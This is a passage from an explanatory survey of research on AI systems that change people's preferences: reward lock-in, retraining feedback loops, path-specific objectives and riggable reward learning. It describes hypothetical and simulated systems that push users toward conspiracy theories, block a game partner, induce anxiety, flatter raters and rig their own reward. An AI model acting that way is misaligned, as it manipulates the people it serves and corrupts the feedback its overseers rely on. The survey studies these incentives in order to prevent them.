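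Separating the months assumes that Alice's taste has changed, and the data may not show whether it has. She might still love salty soup and be ordering the mild one on her doctor's advice. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single set of data isn't enough to recover both a person's reward function and their way of choosing, even if we favour simple explanations.

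### Lock-in

Even a perfect estimate from January may be out of date by March. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when a system goes on using one anyway. Under their initial-preference objective, the person's preferences at the start score every step:

U_IR(ξ) = the sum, over steps t = 0 to H − 1, of R_θ(0)(s, a, s′).

The common approach of learning a reward model and then training a system to maximise it can amount to this objective. Suppose a company learns a reward model for a therapy chatbot from a user who currently approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained to maximise that reward may encourage those ways of thinking, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

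A system that keeps optimizing for someone's old preferences can restore those preferences and make them last. Suppose the designers learn Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist. He scores each conspiracy theory at +100 and inaction at −100. Halfway through a ten-step interaction, a friend talks him out of it. Bob would now score another conspiracy theory at −100, but the objective still scores it at +100. Over the last five steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns +500 and inaction earns −500. The highest-scoring policy therefore shows him more of them, and he becomes a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others use for the risk that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values.

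The system in this example restores Bob's beliefs only as a by-product of serving him content, but in another example, based on the cooking game Overcooked, a robot has a reason to keep a player's preferences as they are. The two make onion soup together. The player cares about the team's score and also enjoys carrying plates, but at first gets no pleasure from carrying onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more, and delivering a single onion makes the two tasks equally enjoyable. The player would then carry more onions and fewer plates, which is worth less under the player's original preferences. The robot therefore does best by blocking the player's way to the onions, even when picking one up would take almost no effort and raise the team's score.

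The robot has this incentive even though its reward function is frozen, because its score depends on what actually happens, not on a prediction made from the player's original preferences. The player acts on their current preferences, so the robot can raise its score by controlling those preferences. Freezing the reward function removes only part of the incentive if the person's later behaviour still affects the score.

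### The reluctant poet

The initial-preference objective can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

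The −10 in this table is from the paper, and the other scores are invented:

| | Assistant encourages poetry | Assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Derek's original preferences | +5 | 0 |
| Derek's preferences as a poet | −10 | 0 |

Over ten steps, constant encouragement earns 50 points by Derek's original preferences, so the assistant encourages him throughout. By the preferences he has at each step, the total is 5 − 90 = −85. If he later scored life as a poet at −1,000, the assistant would still make the same choice, because it counts only his original scores. The objective can therefore lead to arbitrarily bad results by the person's preferences at the time.

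Derek's original preferences were about what he did with his life, and didn't include a wish to go on wanting it. One could defend the assistant by pointing out that he knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway, so the example doesn't prove that the assistant treats him badly. It does show that a system can serve someone's original preferences and still change them.

In another example from the paper, the system gets its result by changing the person's preferences. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks only one. Under his original preferences, drinking one unit scores −1 and drinking two scores 0. His assistant makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. This is ideal under his original preferences, but it scores −5 under his new, anxious ones. Carroll and colleagues admit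 that the story is rather implausible, although people do something similar to themselves when they set their watches five minutes fast.

### Why retraining may not help

The company could keep relearning what people want. Carroll and colleagues examine this approach by working out the best actions for a system that makes a new plan at every step and scores the whole plan by the person's preferences at that moment. This system stops encouraging Derek as soon as he is unhappy as a poet, though it will start again if giving up poetry revives his ambition. But it keeps giving Bob conspiracy theories, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he wants more of them. Retraining therefore helps people who regret how they have changed, but not those who have come to approve of the change.

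Retraining a model as people change can even do harm. Suppose that each month, in a large population of users like Bob, 1 percent of non-believers start believing conspiracy theories they find elsewhere, and 20 percent of believers lose interest if left alone. The share of believers will settle at about 5 percent. But suppose a recommender is retrained every month on each user's current preferences, and shows believers enough conspiracy theories to stop them losing interest. If nobody believed at the start, 45 percent will believe after five years and the share will keep rising, even though the recommender never converted anyone. A model frozen on the non-believers' preferences would have shown no conspiracy theories, and the share would have levelled off near 5 percent.

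Retraining can cause something similar in models that generate text or images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generator whose developers train each version on outputs that users picked from the last one. In each round, a user sees several candidates and is more likely to pick one that matches their preferences. After each retraining, users' preferences move part of the way towards the model's average output. Wei and colleagues prove that if the developers train only on users' picks, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users' preferences come to match it. They call this "winner lock-in".

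A small version of their model shows how the head start can matter more than what users wanted. Suppose a generator makes watercolours and photographs, and each user picks from a very large number of candidates. Let d be the users' preference for watercolours over photographs, from −1 to 1. With a moderate setting for how sharply users choose, each round multiplies the ratio of watercolours to photographs by e^d. The preference then moves halfway towards the new mix:

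d ← ½d + ½(share of watercolours − share of photographs).

Users start with a slight preference for watercolours, d = 0.1, but only 40 percent of the first version's pictures are watercolours.

| Share of watercolours | Users' preferences stay fixed | Preferences drift | Preferences drift, and half the training data is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After 5 rounds | 52% | 31% | 49% |
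| After 10 rounds | 64% | 3% | 50% |

If users' preferences stayed fixed, their picks would gradually correct the generator. When preferences drift, a single round makes users slightly prefer photographs, and from then on their picks make the imbalance worse. Within ten rounds, the watercolours that users originally preferred have almost disappeared, even though the developers have accurate data about users' current preferences at each round.

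In the last column, half of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference set with equal numbers of each kind of picture. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data the system ends up in the same place wherever it starts. Their proof relies on a limit to how much one round can magnify a difference between two versions of the model. With the setting used here that limit is about 139, so the proof guarantees this result only with more than 99 percent reference data, although half is enough in this example.

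The reference set prevents the collapse, but it also determines where users' tastes end up. Wei and colleagues offer an algorithm for choosing the reference data and their share of the training set to keep a desired amount of variety at the lowest cost. To use it, developers need to know how users' preferences respond to what the model produces, so they need an influence model of the whole population. Experiments with image and text generators agreed with the theory. However, the theory assumes people come to like whatever they see more of, and the studies of sweet food found no consistent such effect.

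### When a fixed model is the better choice

Some writers on AI alignment distinguish static alignment, in which a system keeps serving what people wanted when it was trained, from dynamic alignment, in which it serves what they want now. A dynamic system doesn't hold people to opinions they have outgrown. But influence can change what Alice wants now, unlike what she wanted in January. The retrained recommender and the picture generator are another argument for static alignment. Neither has to aim to change anyone, but after enough updates both serve preferences they helped to produce. A fixed record from before the first update would show how those preferences had changed.

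A fixed model also does little harm if people change slowly compared with how long the system uses it. Suppose Alice has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of changing her mind about something. A model frozen today has a 0.1 percent chance of being out of date tomorrow, 3 percent after a month and 31 percent after a year. A travel assistant that finishes her booking in ten minutes may as well use a frozen model. Updating can also add error, since an estimate from Alice's last five dinners was typically 19 points off through chance alone. If her taste had moved by only five points since the designers made a careful estimate, they would do better to keep that estimate.

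Sometimes people want a system to hold them to what they said earlier. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food, she wanted it to keep using her preferences from that day, so an assistant that updated on every craving would be no help. But her request covered only food, and a frozen reward function would also hold her to the music and holidays she liked at the time. Her assistant could store the request as a rule about food, with a way to cancel it that she agreed to in advance, and keep updating its model of her other preferences.

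### Ignoring influence does not prevent it

Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving preference change out of a model does more harm than good. They compare it to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that developers can make a system fair by withholding information such as race. A lender's model that isn't given applicants' race can still disadvantage one group, because postcodes and incomes are correlated with race. Without a record of race, the lender also finds it harder to check for discrimination. Similarly, most systems will affect their users' preferences whether or not the developers intended it, and developers who don't model the change will struggle to notice or reduce it.

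They also answer the worry that a model of preference change would help manipulators. A company that wants to influence people in a particular way can already reward a system for doing so, without any theory of changing preferences. Training a system to avoid unwanted side effects on people is much harder, and they expect the model to help with that.

The comparison fits systems whose training rewards them for what people do later. The polarising recommender was one such system, and it used clicks as a proxy for opinions, much as postcodes can be a proxy for race. The comparison fits less well when people's later behaviour doesn't affect the reward, because freezing the model then does remove a reason to influence them.

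Side effects remain even then, and their importance depends on how much the system can change someone before its designers next check. Booking one flight for Alice will hardly change her values. A companion chatbot that talks with her every evening for three years could change them a great deal, even with no incentive to do so, and its frozen model would not reflect the change. For a therapy chatbot, a model that never changes is wrong by design, because users come to it hoping to think differently.

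The argument against unawareness shows that somebody needs a model of influence, but not that the system talking to Alice must use it. A company could score its recommender with a frozen model of users' preferences and give a separate team an influence model. Every few months, the team would estimate how far users' preferences have moved from those in the frozen model and how much of that change the recommender caused.

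## Can a system know how people respond without having a reason to use it?

A system can have an influence model and still gain nothing by using it on people, if its objective ignores the effects of that influence. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an early version of this idea, which came from Chris Olah. The system picks the action that gets the most of some quantity, not counting any effect that passes through one chosen channel. In the post's example, the quantity is reward and the channel is the source code of the program that calculates it. The system might know exactly how to rewrite that code, but doing so would not improve its score.

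Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to long series of decisions, with people's preferences as one of the channels to ignore.

### Scoring an action as if preferences had taken another course

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs meet both conditions. People disagree about which beliefs are best, and it might be unethical to build any ranking of them into a product. Things other than preferences can also be delicate, such as a market price for a trading system, because deliberately moving the price may be illegal even if the owner knows which price would be best.

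Designers usually respond to a bad incentive by correcting the reward. For delicate parts of the world, Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive instead, with what they call a path-specific objective:

score(a) = the expected total reward if the system takes action a, but θ follows the course it would have taken under a baseline action.

Everything except θ responds to a as it really would. The designers can set the course of θ in three ways:

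- **Baseline policy:** they choose a policy they trust and simulate how preferences would develop under it.
- **Assumed drift:** they write down a rule for how preferences usually change, whatever the system does.
- **Fixed value:** they hold preferences where they are, as the frozen preference model of Everitt and colleagues does.

Suppose Alice's assistant plans two months of dinners and then a soup. She now prefers salty soup. As in the earlier example, low-salt dinners give her an 80 percent chance of coming to prefer mild soup, and ordinary dinners give her a 10 percent chance. The kitchen's excellent mild soup is worth 10 points to someone who prefers mild and 2 to someone who prefers salty. Its mediocre salty soup is worth 1 and 5. If the dinners themselves all score the same, these are the expected scores for the best choice of soup:

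| How the score treats Alice's later taste | After low-salt dinners | After ordinary dinners |
|---|---|---|
| As it would really be | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Baseline policy of ordinary dinners | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Assumed drift of 45 percent | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Fixed at her present taste | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With an ordinary objective, the assistant gains 3.8 points by changing what Alice likes. With any of the other three objectives, the choice of dinners doesn't affect the score, even if the assistant knows both percentages.

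Of the three options, a fixed value needs only a frozen model, an assumed drift needs a drift model, and a baseline policy needs the 10 percent figure, which is part of an influence model. The drift figure of 45 percent is too high for Alice if she eats ordinary dinners, so the assistant would plan to serve mild soup, expecting a change that probably wouldn't happen.

Farquhar and colleagues add that the baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. A company would break this rule if it re-estimated the assumed drift every month from the assistant's own records. Serving more low-salt dinners this month would raise next month's estimate, so the assistant would again have an incentive to serve them.

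The objective doesn't reward keeping Alice's taste the same either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al.) explains that a system with an incentive to preserve preferences might prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments. Without an incentive in either direction, a system has no reason to interfere.

### The person on the river path

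Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10 points, but a person standing beside the river blocks the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points in itself but clears the short way.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, which earns 10 points. The modified agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it scores plans as if the person stays on the path. Under this scoring, barging and then taking the short way earns 0 because the short way is still blocked. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

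Here a penalty would have worked just as well. If the penalty for barging were 11 points, the ordinary agent's plan would score −1, so the agent would go the long way. The designers can choose such a penalty because they know that pushing people into rivers is bad, and roughly how bad, but they don't have a similar figure for each way somebody's politics could change.

The modified agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a clumsy version that takes a random action a tenth of the time. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, the fixed value becomes "in the river" at its next decision, and it takes the short path. This version earns an average of 1.43 points, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging included, which is still better than if it had always ignored the open path.

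This flexibility is useful on a river path but less clearly useful with preferences. If a recommendation accidentally turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a recommender that updated its fixed value in this way would then serve his new preferences, much as a regularly retrained system would. The clumsy agent also earns more actual reward than the flawless one, 1.43 points compared with 1. A company that compared versions by their actual reward would therefore pick the clumsy one, and could select for "accidents" as a result.

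### Removing the incentive from a recommender

Selection of this sort causes the problem in the recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues built and Farquhar and colleagues later used. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and they come back more often when they get articles they like.

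Each recommender learned only to predict the next click, so nothing in its own training rewarded it for changing users. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine learning systems. They ran 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This made a recommender more likely to be kept and copied if its earlier choices had made its users more predictable.

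Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Part of this change came with better accuracy. But among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, the selected ones had changed their users more than equally accurate unselected ones.

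Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation 100 times with different random seeds and changed only the score used for selection. It now measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had followed a baseline course. They tried all three ways of setting that course:

- The baseline policy recommended articles at random, and the researchers simulated what users' interests would have become.
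- The assumed drift made each user's favourite topic slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- The fixed value was each user's interests at the start.

The fixed value slowed the change in interests without stopping it or greatly reducing accuracy, and the other two had much the same effect. The baseline policy did slightly better than the rest. The extra calculation added less than 15 percent to training time.

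The mix of users shifted about as fast as before because the researchers chose not to treat loyalty as delicate, reasoning that a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. But Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender can also improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, and the new score leaves that incentive in place. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

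Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy called context swapping, which moves the recommenders between copies of the user population. A recommender that makes its users more predictable therefore soon passes them to another recommender. They first tested the method on a simple game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. An agent that optimizes only for the present step should never cooperate. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did, but population-based training often produced agents that did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although some groups of ten agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

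Swapping recommenders between copies of the population didn't work in the recommender simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies grow apart, so what a recommender learns from one set of users may not suit the next. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, swapping slowed learning at first, so users changed less. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and users ended up changing more. The path-specific objective avoids this problem because each recommender keeps its own users and only the scoring changes.

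### Why removing the incentive was not enough

A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world, which a deliberate attack could easily harm, is also stable, so that accidents rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. They also draw a parallel with computer security, where making users type out a command to delete their files prevents accidents but won't stop an intruder.

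The simulated users are not stable because their interests change depending on which articles they are shown. At each step, the simulation adds 0.003 to a user's interest in the topic shown, then rescales all ten interests so that their squares add up to 1. A user equally interested in all ten topics starts with an interest of 0.32 in each. After 100 articles on one topic, the user's interest in it rises to 0.56 and the other nine interests fall to 0.28 each. If the 100 articles had been spread evenly over the ten topics, all ten interests would have stayed close to 0.32.

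A recommender that correctly identified this user's favourite topic and kept showing it would therefore double the user's interest in that topic relative to the others, even if its score didn't reward the change. In this simulation, the same action serves users well and influences them, so a designer can't reduce the influence much further without making the recommendations less accurate or more varied.

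Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* identified this same weakness in the mobile game, where the choices that raised the frozen score also happened to mislead the player. Farquhar and colleagues point out that stability is always a matter of degree. If deliberate actions can harm something, some sequence of accidental actions could harm it too, so the practical question is how likely that sequence is. They think stability is more plausible for an isolated piece of software, such as the program that calculates a system's reward. Real users probably fall between the puzzle box and the simulation, since the studies of salt found that people come to like what they are served, while the studies of sweetness found no consistent effect.

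### Who needs to know the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues could calculate what users' interests would have been under random recommendations because they knew the simulation's rules. A company with real users doesn't know the equivalent rules, and it may not be able to learn what it needs for the same calculation from experiments alone.

The difficulty is that the objective combines the world as it would be after the system's action with the person as they would be after the baseline. Suppose every user would visit a site daily with a new feed and weekly with the baseline feed. How often people visit affects whether they come to like pandas and whether they have the patience for a long video, and they watch a long panda video only if both are true. Half of all users would like pandas if they visited weekly, and half would have the patience if they visited daily.

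To score the new feed, the company needs the share of users who would like pandas as weekly visitors and would have the patience as daily visitors. If the two are unrelated, the share is 25 percent, but it could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. No experiment can determine it, because the company can observe a user visiting weekly or daily, but not both over the same months. Farquhar and colleagues cite a general result from 2005 that experiments cannot determine the score when the action affects something, here the frequency of visits, that then affects the score both through preferences and by a separate route. In their model this happens whenever the effects last more than one step.

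A simulator solves the problem because the designers can run the same user through both feeds. But a simulator that shows how users' preferences respond to different feeds is an influence model, so the designers would have to build what the recommender is supposed to have no reason to use, and keep colleagues from using it for other purposes. Earlier work by Carroll and colleagues showed that one learned model of users could train both a recommender that influenced people heavily and one that limited its influence.

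Without a simulator, designers can assume that the two properties are unrelated, or use an assumed drift or a fixed value. These assumptions may give the wrong baseline, but Farquhar and colleagues show that they still remove the incentive to influence preferences, because the score doesn't depend on the system's effect on them. If the baseline is wrong, the system serves people based on a mistaken estimate of their preferences. Designers can therefore remove the incentive without an influence model, but may need one to also keep the system useful.

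### Learning a reward without choosing it

So far the designers have known which preferences to use for the score, or at least how to estimate them. A system that is still learning its reward function from people can also improve its score by affecting what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts as a goal whichever career the parent names. Banking is the easier goal and earns 10 points, while medicine earns 1.

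| What the child knows beforehand | Expected score from asking the mother | Expected score from asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the system will end up with is the same for every policy π:

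Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R is the same for all π,

where h is a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability that the process settles on reward function R after that history. The other two rows pass this test, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career.

The stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that some fact about the world, which the system can't affect, determines the right reward function (or its probabilities), so the system's actions only help to discover it. The parents' shared opinion is such a fact when they agree, but there may be no such fact when they answer independently. For example, if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the "right" career depends on which parent the child asks.

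An example from chess shows why passing the test on averages isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black, and it gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, the point is equally likely to depend on a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then lose.

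Riggable processes can also lead a system to accept a certain loss. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. If the mother is sure to say banker, asking her still earns 9, while asking the father earns 1. The child therefore asks the mother, accepting a loss under either career's reward function to get the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to such behaviour, and that unriggable processes never lead to it.

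Their remedy is to make the reward depend on what people would have said under a default policy. In their example, a system told to maximise whatever reward somebody will have written in an envelope in an hour can increase the reward by writing in the envelope itself. Writing in it no longer affects the reward if the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the system on.

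Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and each step cost 0.1 points. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the correct career was the one she would name. These are the agents' scores by that standard:

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Learner with the default policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
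| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner asks the mother even though it can already predict her answer, because banking becomes the official goal only once it hears her say so. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes straight for the money. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, so it earns 4.9 points by its own count. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer. The third row is set up to favour the remedy, since the mother's answer is correct only because the researchers made asking her the default. The second row is more convincing, because both parents would have told the agent that it was wrong.

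For Alice, the remedy might mean using the answer she would have given on the first day to a plainly worded question, which the assistant can learn by asking her that day. But if the default is what she would say next year had she never used an assistant, nobody can ask her. The assistant would have to estimate it, and would need a model of how its own dinners and conversations have influenced her answers so that it can discount that influence and not be rewarded for it.

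An AI with an uninfluenceable reward can still have some reasons to influence people. Farquhar and colleagues note that this line of work assumes that whatever determines the reward doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, but preferences do affect it, because people act on them. The robot in the cooking game had a fixed reward function and still gained by controlling which tasks the player came to enjoy.

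Another drawback, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is that a learning process that people can correct while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process unriggable, the designers would have to settle nearly everything beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is hard to accept when people's preferences are expected to change, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

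### Can an indifferent system explain anything?

All these designs are meant to make a system indifferent to what people end up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks this indifference matches our intuitions about manipulation quite well. New information that changes our desires bothers us less if nobody selected it to change them in a particular direction. But he rejects the approach for the systems he studies, hypothetical general AIs with motivations loosely modelled on the human brain.

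He objects that the most important use for such a system is to discover things that are true, important and hard to grasp, and then explain them to us. He doubts that it could explain them "without caring whether the person winds up understanding it". A good teacher notices where a student is confused and tries another explanation. The teacher is searching for ways to change what the student thinks, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, this will also affect what the student wants.

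One reader replied that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose Alice's assistant can explain the link between salt and blood pressure in three ways:

| Explanation | Chance that Alice understands it | Chance that she decides to eat less salt |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line summary | 20% | 25% |
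| A worked example using her own readings | 80% | 45% |
| A frightening story about a stroke | 40% | 70% |

Byrnes's objection applies to an assistant that is rewarded for neither her understanding nor her decision. It has no reason to give more than the one-line summary, which takes the least work. An assistant rewarded for her decision tells the frightening story, and one rewarded for her understanding gives the worked example. The worked example also changes some decisions, but the assistant gets no reward for that. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the designers have treated only her preferences as delicate and let the system pursue understanding, as they did with loyalty.

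The reply works only if understanding can be measured separately from agreement. If a grader assumes that anyone who still wants salty soup can't have understood, the assistant is again being rewarded for her decision. It would help to ask her questions with checkable answers, such as what her readings would probably be after a month on each diet. Such questions work less well for arguments about values, where people disagree about what a full understanding would include.

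Stability matters here too. If two worked examples are equally clear but one frightens people, the assistant has no reason to prefer the gentler one.

The reader accepted that some people will understand an argument and still dismiss it out of bias, and that the system would then not try to change their minds. This is a real loss if the argument is a correct warning of danger. But another reader observed that a system determined to correct people would find it hard to tell from the inside whether it was right or had fallen for a conspiracy theory. If the system is wrong, people have a chance to reject the error because the system is indifferent to what they conclude.

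Another reply would permit some influence within narrow limits. For example, a system could help the people who write an AI model's rules understand the relevant considerations, without considering what they will do with that understanding. If it thought they were about to make a mistake, it would leave an open note with its reasons rather than slant its explanations. The commenter who proposed this conceded that the explanations might be worse, but thought that answering the questions people ask would provide most of the benefit.

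Max Harms's stopgap is to penalise an AI system for changing people's values from what they would be if it did nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied by distinguishing plans from values. Telling somebody that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there, whereas telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs changes how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still couldn't use the distinction, because his promising ideas for giving brain-like systems goals only cover simple, concrete ones.

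That limitation need not apply to systems trained in other ways, and Byrnes declines to comment on language models. A company can already train a chatbot on the results of a comprehension test without working out how to describe understanding as a motive. The objection therefore rules out a system that is indifferent to everything in a person's head, but not one that is indifferent only to their values. Harms's line will still be hard to draw in many conversations. An accurate account of how farmers keep pigs may change both what Alice plans to buy and how much she cares about pigs, and the designers would have to decide which of those effects the assistant should ignore.

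## Can a model of someone's values leave out which influences they would accept?

Alice could settle some of this herself, because she has views about how others may change her mind. She might be glad if an article about pig farming led her to care more about pigs, but angry to find that her assistant had spent a month choosing articles to make her care. People generally want to be changed by teachers but not by cults. If such views are among a person's values, a complete model of those values must include which influences the person would accept.

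Suppose Alice comes to like mild soup after two months of low-salt dinners. She may have asked for those dinners, the assistant may have cut the salt without telling her, or it may have lied that her kidneys were failing. The dinners and her final taste are the same in each case. A value model that scores only soups would give all three histories the same total, although Alice would rate them differently.

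The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) has room for part of her objection. It includes the action a, so it can give a lie a low score. But it doesn't include θ′, the preference state that the action leads to, so it can't represent a wish to remain someone who cares about her health. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one preference state to another. For a given next situation s′, the expected score of an action would then be

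Σ_θ′ P(θ′ | θ, a) × R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′).

Here R is the value model and P is the influence model. The designers could record in R how much Alice would mind losing interest in her health without knowing how likely anything is to cause that. But the system needs P to act on her view. A value model must therefore include some information about influence, but stating which changes a person would accept is a different task from predicting those changes.

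### Two people with the same scores

Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't work out from the scores alone which changes are welcome. They use the cases of Bob and Diana, which have the same scores and the same rules of preference change. Most readers would probably want the recommender to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana off her couch. Suppose a system starts with one of them at random. Any objective that depends only on the scores and the preference states treats both alike, so if those intuitions are right, it will be wrong about one of them.

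Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want some peace. They also consider the objection that the model is incomplete and the designers should ask Bob and Diana for what is missing. They doubt that this is possible in an open-ended setting such as social media, where any choice of content may affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

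One more question might be enough to tell these two cases apart. If somebody asked a tired Diana whether she would like to become a person who wants to exercise, she might say yes while still refusing the nudge. Bob would say no to becoming a conspiracy theorist, but he would say yes once the system had converted him. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes notes that the judgement should ideally come before the change, because a brainwashed person is by definition happy with the result. Asking beforehand helps Bob, but it also leaves the decision to people who have not yet experienced what they are judging.

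### Six more ways to choose whose preferences count

Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that moment leads a system to convert him, while scoring by his initial preferences can lock in whatever he believed at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare six other objectives. Bob and Diana share a column in this table because no objective can treat them differently.

| Objective | How it judges a history or policy | What the system does to Bob and Diana |
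|---|---|---|
| Final | Scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with | Influences them |
| Natural-change | Scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing | Leaves them alone |
| Constrained | Scores each step by the preferences of the moment, but allows only policies that leave the course of preferences as it would have been | Leaves them alone |
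| Myopic | Scores only the present step, by present preferences | Leaves them alone at first, but keeps influencing anyone who has already changed |
| Privileged | Scores every step by one set of preferences that the designers choose | Depends on the designers' choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every preference state the person could reach | Leaves them alone |

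The **final** objective is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, once they have refined what they want, but it also rewards the system for changing the preferences they judge by. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 10. With Derek, the reluctant poet, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for the final judgement. With the invented scores from earlier, ten steps of this earn 9 × 5 = 45 points, although Derek spends most of the time hating his life. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge answers after reading them. They suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

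The **natural-change** objective avoids lock-in by letting the standard of judgement change as the person naturally would have. It resembles a path-specific objective with inaction as its baseline policy. However, it is not designed to help people improve on their natural course, which is what a therapy client pays for. It can also do harm when the system moves people off that course. In the clickbait example, the objective gives ten steps of clickbait 80 points, because a reader who saw only news would keep trusting the site. The actual reader stops trusting it after the first step and gets 8 points in total, compared with 50 from news.

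Under the **constrained** objective, an AI must not influence people's preferences, and it serves people as well as it can within that limit. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this allows is inaction, and it would forbid a tutor from making anyone like mathematics. The constraint also applies only to the probabilities of the different ways preferences could develop. Suppose Alice has an even chance of coming to like mild soup if left alone, and mild soup is cheap half the time. An assistant could make her like it when it is cheap and prevent her from liking it when it isn't. The probabilities would stay the same, so the constraint would allow the assistant to decide her preference for her.

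A **myopic** system ignores the future, so it has no reason to change anyone's preferences for a later benefit. It will still serve clickbait to a trusting reader, and it is less capable at any task that takes planning. The **privileged** objective suits designers who are sure which preferences are right. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky long ago proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone has to decide what they would want, and nobody can reach that state to check the answer. Even if the designers choose the right preferences, the system may move the person away from them, as it does with Derek.

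Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective to permit some influence without specifying which kinds are legitimate. Among the policies that pass the test, it picks one that can't be improved for any preference state without making things worse for another. No version of the person is then worse off than if the system didn't exist. The drawback is caution, since inaction always passes the test and is the only policy that does for Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no other policy passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran expect that the test would often lead to inaction in real situations.

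Yet the same test permits something that few people would call unambiguously desirable. Charlie's assistant can get him to drink two units of water a day instead of one by making him anxious about dehydration. According to Carroll and colleagues' table of best policies, an assistant with this objective does so, because every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one. The anxious Charlie counts his anxiety against both histories, so it cancels out, and the calm Charlie never counts it. No version compares being calm with being anxious, because the reward functions can't score a change in preferences.

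These objectives require different forecasts. A myopic or privileged objective requires only the scores, though the system then can't detect when it is changing someone. The natural-change objective requires a forecast of how people would develop if the system did nothing. The constrained objective requires a forecast of how they would develop under each policy the system considers. The last objective requires at least a list of every preference state the system could bring about.

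### Past, present and future selves

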